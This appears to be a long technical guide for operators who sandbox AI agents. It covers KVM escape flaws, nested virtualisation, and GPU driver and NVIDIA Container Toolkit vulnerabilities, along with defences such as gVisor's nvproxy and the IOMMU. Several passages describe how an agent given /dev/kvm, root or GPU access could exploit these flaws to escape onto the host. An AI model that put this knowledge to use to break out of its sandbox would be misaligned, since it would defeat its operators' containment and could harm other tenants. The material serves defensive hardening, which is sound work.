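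The attacker needs kernel privilege in the guest and at least two virtual processors. A cloud customer normally has both, so MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-46316*, says the attacker needs no privileges on the host beyond running code in an assigned guest. An agent running as an ordinary user in a guest would first need another flaw to gain kernel privilege. But an agent with /dev/kvm meets both conditions as soon as it creates a guest, because it chooses how many processors the guest has and what mode they start in.

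Kim's public demonstration closely matches that last case. A program running as an ordinary user opened the host's /dev/kvm, created a virtual machine and used the flaw to make the host's kernel create a file owned by root. The Arm host was emulated in software for safe testing. Kim says the published code isn't ready for use against a cloud service, partly because it sets up some of the virtual machine's state from the host side, which a workload with access to /dev/kvm can do but a cloud customer can't. The workload would still have to adapt the attack to the host's kernel version and configuration, so the demonstration doesn't show that any agent could do this unaided.

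Kim expects more flaws of this kind and advises readers to check whether a guest can trigger them alone or needs some action on the host. A flaw that needs host action may be harmless to a cloud company, because its own monitor performs those actions. In a container with /dev/kvm, the workload performs them, so an operator who grants the device can't dismiss a KVM bug just because a guest can't trigger it alone.

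The vulnerable code entered Linux in April 2024, and developers merged the fix on 5 June 2026. A kernel's version number doesn't reliably show whether it had the flaw. VirtFusion lists Debian 12, with kernel 6.1, as unaffected because that kernel predates the faulty code. Red Hat's version 9 family uses an older kernel version, 5.14, but was vulnerable because its maintainers had copied the newer code into it. By 8 August, fixed kernels were available for Red Hat's version 9 and 10 families and for Debian 13.

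VirtFusion knows of no practical mitigation except installing a fixed kernel and restarting the host, because Arm guests rely on the affected component for device interrupts. That advice applies to hosts that must keep running guests. If an unpatched Arm host runs only containers, the operator can instead remove the workloads' access to KVM, provided that no virtual machine service gives them another way to start a guest.

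## Nested virtualisation and the escapes it has allowed

Nested virtualisation lets a virtual machine run virtual machines of its own. A phone emulator in a rented cloud machine usually depends on it, as does an agent that develops microVM software inside a virtual machine. L0 is the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on the physical host. L0 runs a virtual machine called L1, which runs another called L2. If the host and L1 both use Linux, each has its own copy of KVM. The recent KVM escapes on Intel and AMD hosts needed nesting, but ITScape did not.

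### One level in hardware

*The Turtles Project* (Ben-Yehuda, Day and colleagues, 2010) points out that Intel and AMD processors support only one level of virtualisation, with no hardware support for a guest that is also a hypervisor. When such a guest (L1) executes the instruction that starts a virtual machine, the processor stops L1 and returns control to the host hypervisor (L0), which has to emulate the instruction.

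Wilhelm explains how KVM does this on AMD processors. L1 prepares a control block, a structure in its own memory that holds L2's registers, the location of its page tables and a list of the events that should interrupt it. L0 can't give this block to the processor, because L1 may have put anything in it. L0 checks the contents, builds a second control block from them and starts L2 with that one. The processor then runs L2 directly, as if it were an ordinary guest of L0.

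When L2 does something that needs a hypervisor, the processor returns control to L0. L0 checks whether L1 is configured to handle that event. If so, L0 restores L1's state and presents the event to L1 as an exit from its own guest. L1 may need to run privileged instructions to respond, so one event in L2 can cause several switches between the levels.

This design comes from Turtles, an IBM project that added nesting to KVM on Intel processors. Ben-Yehuda and colleagues ran other hypervisors, including VMware's, unmodified inside KVM. They expected demand for nesting to grow because operating systems were beginning to include hypervisors, such as the one Windows 7 used to run Windows XP in a virtual machine. According to IBM Research's *An alternative to nested virtualization*, Turtles became the foundation of the nesting code that KVM uses today.

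Processors have since gained features that make nesting faster. A talk summary from Haifux, a Linux club in Haifa, mentions Intel's Shadow VMCS, which lets L1 read and write much of its control structure without exiting to L0 each time. L0 still has to combine the two levels' memory mappings.

### Merging two sets of page tables

Suppose a program in L2 reads a virtual address, and L2's page tables translate it to 20 MiB in L2's physical memory. That memory is part of L1's, and L1's tables place the page at 300 MiB. L1's physical memory is in turn part of the machine's real memory, where L0's tables place the page at 5,000 MiB.

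Because the processor can perform only two of these three translations, L0 lets it use L2's tables for one and supplies a single table, called a shadow page table, that merges the other two. In the example, its entry for 20 MiB contains 5,000 MiB. If L1 maps L2's page *x* to *f*(*x*), and L0 maps L1's page *y* to *g*(*y*), the shadow table should map *x* to *g*(*f*(*x*)). The entry may allow writes only if both L1 and L0 allow them.

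L0 fills in the shadow table as L2 runs. If L2 touches the page at 20 MiB and the table has no entry for it, the processor stops L2 and L0 looks up the address in L1's tables, which map it to 300 MiB. L0 then finds the host page that backs 300 MiB, adds an entry mapping 20 MiB directly to that page, and resumes L2. If L1's tables contain no mapping for the page, L0 passes the fault to L1.

Either half of the mapping can change later. L1 may, for example, move L2's page from 300 to 340 MiB. L0 detects such changes by write-protecting the memory that holds L1's tables, so an ordinary write to them stops L1 and lets L0 delete the outdated shadow entry. If L0 misses a change, L2 keeps using memory that L1 may have given to another of its guests.

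The host may also move the page, say from 5,000 to 9,100 MiB. L0 must then remove the outdated shadow entries, as it does for an ordinary guest. A mistake here is more serious because it exposes memory outside L1.

KVM keeps several records to avoid such mistakes. A reverse map lists the shadow entries that refer to each page of a guest's memory, so that KVM can find them when the page moves. The shadow tables occupy pages of the host's memory, called shadow pages, which KVM reuses where it can and frees when there are too many. Each shadow page has links from the tables above it, entries in the reverse map and a place in KVM's list of active pages. Several virtual processors may use these structures at the same time.

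If KVM frees a shadow page but leaves one of the links in place, the result is a use-after-free, the same class of flaw as ITScape and all three shadow-paging flaws described below. The guest can cause many changes to the shadow tables, choosing their order and speed, so it can keep trying until a rare combination of events occurs.

Ordinary guests on modern hosts don't use this code, because the processor does both address translations for them. The Hacker News (2026) describes the shadow code as a legacy component that nesting brings back into use, even on hosts with the newer hardware support enabled. A host can therefore run for years without using the code, but any guest with access to nesting can reach it.

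### The record since 2021

The table covers four flaws. Each can be exploited by an attacker who has kernel privilege in L1 on a host that offers nesting.

| Flaw | Vulnerable code dates from | Fix | Processors | Most that anyone has shown publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-29657 | Linux 5.10, late 2020 | March 2021 | AMD | A written account of a full escape |
| Amazon's find | Linux 5.13, 2021 | March 2026 | Intel and AMD | Host crashes and corrupted kernel memory |
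| Januscape | August 2010 | June 2026 | Intel and AMD | A host crash |
| Zapscape | July 2020 | July 2026 | AMD and some Intel set-ups | Code running as root on an emulated AMD host |

The 2021 flaw was in how KVM handled L1's control block. KVM checked the block in L1's memory before making its own copy. An L1 with two virtual processors could use one to start L2 and the other to change the block between the check and the copy. KVM could then mix up the saved states of the two guests, and eventually let the attacker read and write the host processor's special control registers.

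Wilhelm assumed this access would give him control of the host, and it did, but working out how took several weeks. The unchecked field had looked harmless, but an October 2020 change to how KVM allocated memory for nesting made it dangerous. Wilhelm found the flaw about five months later and thought most real deployments had never run an affected kernel.

Two Amazon engineers, Alexander Bulekov and Fred Griffoul, found the March 2026 flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Roy (2026) announced it on 30 March in *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free*. KVM could overwrite a shadow entry without deleting the matching record in the reverse map. When the host later did routine work such as moving memory between processors, the kernel could follow that record into freed memory.

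A developer introduced the flaw by moving a few lines of code that had been safe in their old position, reasoning that a valid entry could never change in a way that would cause trouble. This kind of error is hard to catch in review because whether the new version is correct depends on other parts of the memory code.

Roy lists crashes and corruption of the host kernel's memory, and says the corruption might help an attacker escape. That is weaker evidence than a working escape. The engineers reported the flaw on 4 March, and the maintainers had final patches two days later. Obenour (2026) asked on the same mailing list whether the discovery came from Amazon's work to offer nesting to its customers. This is plausible because Amazon had launched the feature in February, but Roy doesn't say in the announcement.

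The flaw Roy announced also had no CVE number yet, the standard identifier for a published vulnerability. The Hacker News mentions a shadow-paging use-after-free, CVE-2026-46113, that developers fixed in May. This may be the flaw Roy announced, so counting them separately could be a mistake.

### Januscape

Hyunwoo Kim disclosed CVE-2026-53359 in *Januscape* (2026) on 6 July, when an embargo ended. The flaw had been in Linux for about 16 years. When KVM needed a shadow page, it looked for an existing one with the right guest address but did not check that it was the right kind. Two kinds of shadow page can have the same address but do different jobs, and reusing the wrong one left KVM's records inconsistent. The one-line fix adds the missing check.

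Usually the kernel detects the inconsistency and halts the whole machine to prevent further damage. The outcome can be more dangerous if the kernel has already reused the freed page for another purpose, according to The Hacker News, because KVM's clean-up code then writes to memory it no longer owns. The attacker can choose where the write lands but not what it contains.

Kim published only a program that crashes the host, which also takes down every other customer's virtual machine on the same computer. The program runs as a kernel module in the guest and needs between a few seconds and a few minutes. Kim also reports having a complete exploit that runs code as root on the host, but has withheld it. Kim says this exploit succeeded in Google's kvmCTF, which is some outside evidence for it.

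kvmCTF is a programme that pays researchers to attack KVM. According to Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024), a participant books time on a virtual machine, the only guest on a physical server, and tries to attack the server's kernel. The participant proves success by retrieving a secret value called a flag. Only flaws unknown to the developers qualify. Google opened the programme in June 2024 with rewards from $10,000, for a limited kind of memory read, to $250,000 for a full escape. Crashing the host is worth $20,000.

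Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid the top sum, $250,000, for Januscape. This is consistent with Kim's description of a full escape, though Kim's announcement gives no amount.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* lists two severity scores for the flaw, 7.8 from Red Hat and 8.8 from the official CVE record. Both reflect the same possible damage, and they differ only because Red Hat rates the attack as difficult. That rating is reasonable for the full escape, since the attacker has to win a race and then make use of a very limited write, but the crash is much easier to cause.

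### Zapscape

Kim found Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561, in the same part of KVM and reported it on 11 July, five days after publishing Januscape. The maintainers merged a fix on 21 July, and Kim made the flaw public on 6 August.

Before adding entries to a shadow table, KVM checked that the table's root (its top page) was still valid, then made sure that enough shadow pages were free, reclaiming old ones if necessary. The Hacker News explains that this reclaiming could invalidate the root KVM had just checked. KVM still attached new pages to it, and later clean-up could free one of those pages while a list still referred to it. The fix moves the check to after the reclaiming.

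On Intel hosts, this attack works under narrower conditions than Januscape. Intel's second-level page tables can have four or five levels, and Kim says in *Zapscape* that the attack works only if the host offers L1 both formats. AMD hosts have no equivalent condition.

Kim released a complete exploit this time. It targets AMD and runs on a computer that QEMU emulates in software, where it makes the host's kernel create a file owned by root. Kim says that to use it in a cloud, an attacker would have to move part of it into a guest kernel module and adapt it to the host's kernel, which Kim calls "not a difficult task." Nobody has publicly demonstrated the attack on a real cloud service. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) report no sign that attackers had used either flaw against its customers.

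The demonstration ran on Linux 7.1.3, the release that had fixed Januscape in that series. Administrators who had patched promptly in July were therefore still vulnerable to a flaw with almost the same effect. Kim recommends a permanent process for patching hosts, and KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312*, published on 21 November 2026, already describes another KVM flaw. It lets a virtual machine running its own hypervisor reach host memory on AMD servers.

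An administrator can put all these flaws out of a guest's reach by turning nesting off, provided the host uses the processor's second-level tables for ordinary guests. Even then, a guest may still escape by other routes. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* describes an escape through Linux's networking code that exploits no flaw in KVM.

### Which kernel is at risk

The consequences of granting /dev/kvm depend on which kernel provides the device node. In a container on a physical server, that is the server's kernel, so any virtual machine the workload starts is an L1 guest, and the workload has full kernel privilege inside it. If the server allows nesting, the workload can also start an L2 guest and so meet the main conditions for all four flaws in the table.

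Kim's Zapscape demonstration, like the one for ITScape, starts with an ordinary program that opens the host's /dev/kvm. Kim says the exploit is easier and more reliable this way than from inside a rented machine.

When a container runs on a rented cloud machine, the provider's hypervisor is L0, the rented machine is L1, and the workload's virtual machine is L2. The container's /dev/kvm belongs to the rented machine's kernel, so a workload that exploits this KVM gains control of the rented machine and the other containers on it. It still has to get past the provider's hypervisor to reach the physical server.

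An attacker who controls the rented machine has the L1 kernel privilege needed to attack the provider. The attacks on the rented machine and the provider could even use the same flaw, since both kernels may contain the same KVM code. However, to reach the shadow code in the rented machine's KVM, the workload's guest must start a guest of its own, at a third level. The operator can prevent this by turning off nesting inside the rented machine, and containers there can still start ordinary guests.

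| Where the workload runs | Whose KVM it can attack directly | What a successful escape gains |
|---|---|---|
| Container with /dev/kvm on a physical server | The server's | The physical server |
| Container with /dev/kvm on a rented machine | The rented machine's | The rented machine and its containers |
| Root on a rented machine that has nesting | The provider's | The provider's physical server |

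The last row matters for agents that have their own virtual machine. According to Arnold, the danger comes from any guest user or process that can load a kernel module or supply a new kernel. Root can normally do both. An operator who gives an agent root in a virtual machine therefore has good reason to leave nesting off unless the agent's task needs it.

The same division determines who has to install a fix. Google Cloud patched its running hosts in July and August, which protects L0, and told customers that their managed virtual machines needed no action. But a customer who starts virtual machines inside a rented machine also runs a hypervisor in that machine's kernel, and has to update it separately. Otherwise a container with /dev/kvm could still take over the rented machine.

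Nesting can put customers at risk even if they don't use it. Google Cloud warned in its July bulletin that any virtual machine on an Intel server with nesting support was potentially exposed, whether or not it used nesting. An attacker could rent one virtual machine on the server, escape from it and control the others. An operator worried about this can rent a physical server that no other customer shares.

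### Why cloud customers wanted nesting

In 2022, IBM Research said that most cloud providers still did not support nesting, and gave security as one reason. Nesting adds code to the host's hypervisor, which enlarges its attack surface, and IBM's examples of known flaws include the one Wilhelm found. Nested machines also had slow disk and network access, and they could not use AMD's and Intel's memory encryption for virtual machines, which worked through only one layer of virtualisation.

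Amazon introduced nested virtualisation in February 2026. Customers had been asking for it since at least 2018. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* reports that it is available on three families of Intel-based machines, with either KVM or Microsoft's Hyper-V as the hypervisor inside. Machines with Amazon's own Arm processors don't support it. Customers have to request nesting when they launch a machine.

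Before that, anyone who wanted to run virtual machines on Amazon's service had to rent a whole physical server. Many developers rented Apple Macs from Amazon because they were the smallest and cheapest physical machines it offered. The new option suits people who run phone emulators or simulate the electronics in cars. Anurag Goel, who runs the hosting company Render, welcomed it because it allows Firecracker and other microVMs to run without expensive physical servers.

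Michael Boulos, a software engineer at Google, whose cloud had offered nesting years earlier, gives another reason in the same article. He says customers will sometimes give up some peak performance to manage all their machines in the same way. An organisation that uses ordinary virtual machines for everything else can start, replace and delete its emulator hosts with the same tools. Amazon still recommends physical servers for work that is sensitive to performance or delay.

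Nesting can also improve security, depending on the alternative. A virtual machine with access to nesting can reach more of the host's kernel than one without it, including code with a poor recent security record. A workload that doesn't need to start virtual machines gains nothing from this extra exposure. But if the workload does need them, the usual alternative is a container with /dev/kvm on a physical server. There, an attacker needs only a single KVM flaw to take over the server, and the container can reach the nesting code by default anyway. Putting that container inside a virtual machine makes the attacker break through another kernel first.

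The outer virtual machine improves security even though both layers may share a flaw. The attacker has to make the exploit work twice, against kernels that may differ in version and configuration, and a failed attempt is likely to crash the machine and end the attack. The operator can also delete the outer virtual machine after each task, which removes any changes the agent made to its kernel.

IBM Research proposed a way to avoid nesting. A virtual machine would ask the host to create a second one beside it, using some of the first machine's memory and processors. The two would run at the same level, so L0 would have no tables to merge. The first machine would still start and stop the second and handle its network traffic. IBM compares this to Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon feature that creates a small, restricted virtual machine from part of a larger one's resources.

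Such an arrangement could serve an agent that only needs to operate a phone or a desktop, since the agent is unaffected by which level the guest runs at. It would not help an agent that develops a virtual machine monitor, because that agent has to open /dev/kvm and send the commands itself.

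## GPU access through the host's driver

An operator can often avoid giving a workload /dev/kvm by starting the virtual machine on its behalf. The operator can't use the GPU on behalf of an agent that trains a neural network or writes GPU code, because the agent's own programs have to use the hardware. In a container, those programs send commands straight to the GPU's driver in the host's kernel. NVIDIA's GPUs also need set-up software that runs on the host before the container starts, and that software has had serious flaws of its own.

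### From a CUDA call to the kernel

Programs usually compute on NVIDIA GPUs through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general-purpose computation. Suppose an agent writes a Python script that multiplies two large matrices using PyTorch, a machine-learning library. PyTorch calls the CUDA library. All this code runs in the container without special privileges. To set up the GPU and reserve memory on it, the CUDA library opens NVIDIA's device nodes and sends ioctls to the driver.

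gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for that sandbox's GPU support, traces these calls through the driver's source code. A CUDA program needs /dev/nvidiactl, which takes general commands, and a numbered node such as /dev/nvidia0 for each GPU. The kernel module nvidia.ko handles both. The program also needs /dev/nvidia-uvm, which belongs to a second module, nvidia-uvm.ko. This module manages memory that the processor and the GPU share, and moves pages between main memory and the GPU's own memory when either one touches them.

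The driver represents everything a program sets up as a tree of objects and gives the program a numeric handle for each one. By default, it stops a program from using objects created through a different open of /dev/nvidiactl. This check is the main separation between programs that share the driver.

To share a block of GPU memory with the program, the CUDA library opens a device node again to get a new file descriptor, then sends an ioctl that attaches the memory to that descriptor. It then calls mmap on the descriptor, which makes the memory appear in the program's address space. Data such as the two matrices generally travels through mappings like this one, so most of it never passes through an ioctl.

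A program can also let the GPU use the program's own memory. It passes the driver an address, and the driver pins the pages at that address so that the kernel can't move them while the GPU may still use them.

### What a system-call filter can check

Seccomp cannot check the data behind an ioctl, which matters more for NVIDIA's driver than for most because a few command numbers cover most of what the driver does. NV_ESC_RM_ALLOC can create many kinds of object, and a field in memory determines which kind. NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL carries a second command number among its parameters and is "essentially another level of ioctls", according to gVisor's document.

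The same document lists 14 ioctls that a minimal CUDA program sent to nvidia.ko. The program used one of them, NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL, to send more than a dozen different commands. A filter that allowed only those 14 ioctl numbers would still let through every control command and every kind of object.

A stricter check has to read the parameters and prevent the program from changing them afterwards, since a second thread could replace a harmless value with a harmful one before the driver reads it. The safe method is to copy the parameters, check the copy and give the driver only the copy.

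### How nvproxy forwards a call

gVisor can do this because its user-space kernel, the Sentry, already handles the workload's system calls. An optional part of the Sentry called nvproxy provides its own versions of NVIDIA's device nodes. When a program opens one, nvproxy opens the real node on the host and keeps that descriptor for itself.

When the program sends an ioctl, nvproxy looks up the command and refuses it if there is no code to handle it. Otherwise, it copies the parameters, and everything they point to, into the Sentry's memory. It then replaces each pointer with the address of the Sentry's copy, sends the ioctl to the host's driver and copies the results back to the program.

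nvproxy also has to translate file descriptors. In the memory-sharing steps above, the program has to tell the driver which new descriptor to attach the memory to. The program's descriptor 9 may refer to a different file in the Sentry, or to none, so nvproxy substitutes the Sentry's number for the intended file.

Copying doesn't work for memory that a program shares with the GPU, because both have to use the same pages. In the 2023 design, the Sentry temporarily maps the program's pages into its own address space, passes the mapping's address to the driver and removes the mapping after the call. It keeps the pages reserved until the program frees the matching object.

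nvproxy doesn't reimplement the driver. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, it forwards commands with minimal intervention, which keeps the performance cost negligible. Once a program has mapped GPU memory, its reads and writes don't go through the Sentry at all. Shared memory has to work this way because the GPU itself triggers some of the page movements, and the Sentry cannot intercept those.

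### Permitted commands, features and nodes

NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that ioctl parameters will keep the same layout from one driver release to the next. If nvproxy used the wrong layout, it could treat an ordinary number as an address. It therefore has separate definitions for each driver version it supports, and normally runs only if the host's driver exactly matches one of those versions.

gVisor keeps a separate list of permitted ioctls for each driver version. Its developers built the lists by running many GPU programs to see which commands the programs needed. gVisor's code documentation shows that the lists also cover control commands and object types, which a seccomp filter cannot check.

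Exact matching can delay security fixes, because when NVIDIA patches its driver, the operator needs a gVisor release that supports the patched version. gVisor bases its supported versions on those available in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed Kubernetes service, and drops those that GKE drops. An operator can force nvproxy to treat an unsupported driver as a supported one, but gVisor's developers reject bug reports from such set-ups and warn that old drivers are generally insecure. Checking the supported versions before choosing a driver is better than forcing an unsupported one.

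NVIDIA divides its driver's features into groups called driver capabilities, which are unrelated to Linux's capabilities. By default, nvproxy allows compute, which CUDA needs, and utility, which monitoring tools use. The operator can add graphics and video, but each exposes more of the host's driver, so an agent that only trains models shouldn't have either.

nvproxy also withholds several device nodes. The workload gets /dev/nvidiactl, /dev/nvidia-uvm and the numbered GPU nodes. It doesn't get /dev/nvidia-drm, which connects to Linux's graphics subsystem, or /dev/nvidia-modeset, which supports display settings. The nodes under /dev/nvidia-caps, used mainly for dividing a GPU into partitions, are missing too.

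### What nvproxy cannot stop

The Sentry still handles the system calls a GPU program makes to open files, start processes and use the network. One example from gVisor is CVE-2022-0185, a Linux flaw that attackers reach through namespaces and capabilities. The workload uses the Sentry's versions of both, so it cannot reach the flaw even with nvproxy on. This protection is valuable for AI software, which often includes large third-party libraries with ordinary bugs.

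If an ioctl that nvproxy forwards has a flaw, a harmful request reaches the host's driver much as it would from an ordinary container, and gVisor's developers say the sandbox is then vulnerable too. They recommend updating the driver promptly, with or without gVisor.

nvproxy does help when the flaw is in a feature it doesn't support, but nobody knows how often that happens. In 2023 the developers noted that NVIDIA published driver vulnerabilities in batches every three or four months, with too little detail to tell how many of them parameter checks could block. The permitted list also comes from what real programs use, so it includes the driver's busiest code. An operator should count nvproxy as a partial defence against driver flaws and a strong one against most other kernel flaws.

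The finer checks also depend on the Sentry remaining intact. gVisor puts a seccomp filter around the Sentry in case an attacker takes it over, but the design document says the filter cannot distinguish between control commands or kinds of object. An attacker who controls the Sentry could therefore send commands or request objects that nvproxy would have refused. The guide overstates the protection when it says the filter blocks the calls needed to exploit unsupported features.

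gVisor doesn't check DMA buffers either. These are the areas of memory that the GPU reads and writes without going through the processor. If a driver flaw directs the GPU to the wrong memory, nvproxy has no second check, and protection depends on the driver and on the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device may reach.

Google Cloud says in *GKE Sandbox* that gVisor doesn't mitigate every NVIDIA driver vulnerability. The service also offers microVMs, but they don't support GPUs. A GKE customer who wants to sandbox an agent with a GPU therefore has to use gVisor and accept the remaining exposure to the driver.

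### Flaws during container set-up

To use an NVIDIA GPU, a container needs device nodes and the driver's libraries, in versions that match the kernel modules. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds the libraries when Docker or Kubernetes creates the container.

According to Wiz, a cloud security company, the toolkit works with Docker by adding a hook to the container's definition. A hook is a program that runs at a set point while runc creates the container. This one mounts the device nodes, libraries and tools in the container. It runs from the host before the container's main restrictions take effect, and it works on files from the container image, so if an attacker built the image, a privileged program on the host is handling the attacker's files.

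Seccomp filters and nvproxy can't prevent this kind of attack, because they control what the workload does after it starts. The toolkit also supports a newer method, the Container Device Interface (CDI), which uses a prepared description of the nodes and mounts a container needs. CDI avoids some of the vulnerable code, but at least one flaw has affected it.

Wiz found CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that became public in September 2024. The toolkit checked file paths in the image and used them later, and an attacker could change what a path referred to between the two steps. The toolkit would then mount the host's whole filesystem in the container. The mount was read-only, but Wiz could still use it to reach Docker's control socket, start a privileged container and take over the host. At some cloud providers, this allowed Wiz to compromise a Kubernetes cluster that several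 customers shared.

The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.16.1 in their default configuration, but not containers set up with CDI, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024). NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the remaining flaw became CVE-2025-23359. Version 1.17.4 fixed both.

The same company reported CVE-2025-23266 at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of the toolkit's hooks ran with host privileges but took its environment variables from the container image. These variables can affect which code a program loads, so a malicious image could make the hook run the attacker's code as root on the host. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, but in CDI mode, only those before 1.17.5. NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8, and operators who couldn't upgrade could turn off the hook.

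Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates the flaw "Important" rather than "Critical", partly because the attacker needs local access with low privileges in a containerised environment. That rating is reasonable for an ordinary server, but it offers little reassurance to someone who runs an agent's containers, because the operator gives the agent that access on purpose. Who controls the image matters more. An agent that writes its own container images and has them run on a GPU host can change the set-up, as can an outsider who publishes an image for a benchmark, whereas an agent confined to an image that the operator built cannot change it afterwards.

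NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260 on 1 July 2026. Like the 2024 flaw, it is a race between checking something and using it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10 for severity and lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected. It names 1.19.1 as the fix, with no practical mitigation for older versions. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), the flaw also affects versions up to 26.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs NVIDIA's software on Kubernetes machines.

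The published descriptions don't identify which operation contains the race, and the severity scores imply different attacks. Red Hat's score is for an attacker with low privileges who needs no help from anyone else. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives a score of 8.3, for an attacker with no privileges who needs a user to take some action. The 2024 flaw, which required a user to run a malicious image, has the same score and assumptions. Until NVIDIA publishes more, it is safer to assume that an attacker may not need to control the image.

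### Whether gVisor or a microVM would help

Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 affects gVisor. The container's files must still be prepared on the host, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit can mount the wrong directory before gVisor's Sentry has any system calls to intercept. Wiz added that its method for then taking over the host might need adjusting on some Linux distributions.

It is less clear whether gVisor protects against CVE-2025-23266, and Wiz's account of that flaw doesn't discuss gVisor. A change to gVisor proposed by a7i, *feat(nvproxy): support nvidia-container-runtime csv mode*, suggests that exposure depends on the gVisor version and the set-up method. In the older method, gVisor skips NVIDIA's hook and runs the toolkit's underlying configuration program itself. The proposal would make gVisor skip several newer hooks as well, including those that use nvidia-ctk, the program with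 the flaw. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on gVisor in place of the patch.

The public descriptions of CVE-2026-24260 don't make clear whether gVisor is exposed. If the race occurs while the toolkit prepares files, gVisor would be exposed for the same reason as in 2024. GKE uses its own GPU setup software instead of NVIDIA's, so it may avoid flaws specific to the toolkit.

| Flaw | Toolkit versions affected | Complete fix | Containers set up with CDI | gVisor |
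|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.17.4 | Not affected | Affected |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | Affected before 1.17.5 | Probably depends on the set-up |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Unknown | Unknown |

A microVM can contain attacks that use any of the three flaws if the toolkit runs inside it. The GPU's driver is then in the guest's kernel, and a malicious image that defeats the toolkit gains control of only the guest. But if a toolkit on the host prepares the container's files before the microVM starts, the attack can succeed on the host, where the microVM can't contain it. An operator who buys a "microVM with GPU support" should therefore ask whether the toolkit runs in the guest or on the host.

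### NVIDIA's claim about OpenShell

OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source software for running AI agents in sandboxes. A policy file lists the files an agent may use and the network addresses it may contact. OpenShell enforces the file rules with Landlock, a Linux security feature that limits a process's access to files. It also runs the agent as an ordinary user and applies a seccomp filter.

The option `--gpu` gives a sandbox access to the host's GPUs. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* (2026) states that this "does not relax any security control", because the option only allocates hardware and doesn't interact with the policy. The page calls this "passthrough", although the agent's container uses the host's driver. Strictly, passthrough gives a virtual machine control of the device.

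Much of the claim is right. The network rules, the ordinary user account, the list of blocked system calls and the text of the policy file all stay the same. But the file rules that OpenShell enforces do change. *fix(sandbox): restore GPU procfs baseline* (elezar, 2026), by an NVIDIA developer, made OpenShell switch /proc from read-only to read-write whenever a user requests a GPU. The project merged it on 3 June 2026, eight days before the date on NVIDIA's page.

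The kernel presents information about processes and some of its own settings as files in /proc, and CUDA writes its thread names there when it starts. Even if an operator lists /proc as read-only, as the example in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* does, Landlock may still let the sandbox write to it. The practical risk is modest because the agent isn't root and ordinary file permissions still apply. A follow-up proposal would make the exception explicit in the policy, and a reviewer welcomed it because the policy would then show everything the sandbox allows.

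The larger change is that the agent can reach more of the host's kernel code. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists the system calls that the filter blocks, and ioctl isn't among them. An agent with a GPU can therefore send commands of its choosing to the host's NVIDIA driver, with nothing like nvproxy to check them. It could exploit a flaw in the driver even with every control on NVIDIA's list active.

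GPU use can also rule out the protection of user namespaces, which OpenShell can use on Kubernetes so that root in the container is an ordinary user on the host. NVIDIA recommends them for clusters without GPUs, but says it hasn't verified that its GPU plugin works with them. According to OpenShell's introduction, the host also needs the Container Toolkit, which brings the set-up risks described above. OpenShell uses CDI where it can, and CDI would have avoided the 2024 flaw.

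CUDA has also conflicted with OpenShell's seccomp filter. In April 2026, *fix(sandbox): harden seccomp filter to block dangerous syscalls* (johntmyers, 2026) blocked memfd_create, a system call that creates a file in memory with no path on disk. Landlock's path rules do not apply to code run from such a file. A user of versions 0.0.53 and 0.0.54 later found that a CUDA rendering program failed at start-up with error 304, which means an operating-system call failed. The program ran in the same container when started outside OpenShell's restrictions, and a direct test showed that the filter was refusing memfd_create.

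The user's conclusion that the filter was stopping every CUDA program is too broad. In an earlier version of the /proc change, *fix(sandbox): restore GPU filesystem baseline*, elezar (2026) reported that a basic CUDA test passed inside OpenShell once it could write to /proc, even though the filter already blocked memfd_create. A narrower /proc exception failed with the same error 304, so the error number alone doesn't identify the cause. The user had also turned Landlock off without success, which suggests that the rendering program needs memfd_create even though the basic test doesn't.

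NVIDIA's guidance still lists memfd_create as blocked. The user proposed allowing it only for files that the kernel will never execute, an option available since Linux 6.3. This would be better than removing the block for every GPU sandbox, because CUDA could create the files it needs but an agent could not run code from them.

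## Direct memory access, device passthrough and faults in GPU memory

Seccomp, Landlock and nvproxy control what a program does on the processor. But a GPU reads and writes main memory directly, so the host relies on the IOMMU to limit that access. The IOMMU also makes passthrough possible, which puts NVIDIA's large driver in the guest's kernel instead of the host's. The driver's location became more important in 2026, when researchers showed that an ordinary program can take over a host by causing faults in a GPU's memory.

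### What the IOMMU does

Suppose a program uses the GPU to multiply two matrices held in main memory. The driver gives the GPU their addresses, and the GPU reads the numbers itself while the processor does other work. This is called direct memory access (DMA). Disks and network cards use it too.

The processor's page tables don't restrict DMA, because the processor takes no part in it. On a machine with no other check, a device can read and write all of main memory, including the kernel's. Anyone who can choose the addresses a device uses can therefore take over the machine.

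An IOMMU translates the addresses in a device's memory requests before the requests reach main memory. The host's kernel fills in a table for each device, and every entry contains the physical address of one page and the device's read and write permissions for it. If the table has no entry for an address, the IOMMU blocks the access and reports a fault.

Take a guest that has 512 MiB of memory and a GPU of its own. The guest's addresses run from 0 to 512 MiB, but the host has scattered the actual pages around the machine. The guest's driver can tell the GPU to use any address it likes, with these results:

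| Address the GPU uses | Entry in the GPU's table | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MiB | 7,300 MiB | The GPU reaches the guest's memory |
| 101 MiB | 2,048 MiB | The GPU reaches the guest's memory, elsewhere in the machine |
| 600 MiB | None | The IOMMU blocks the access |
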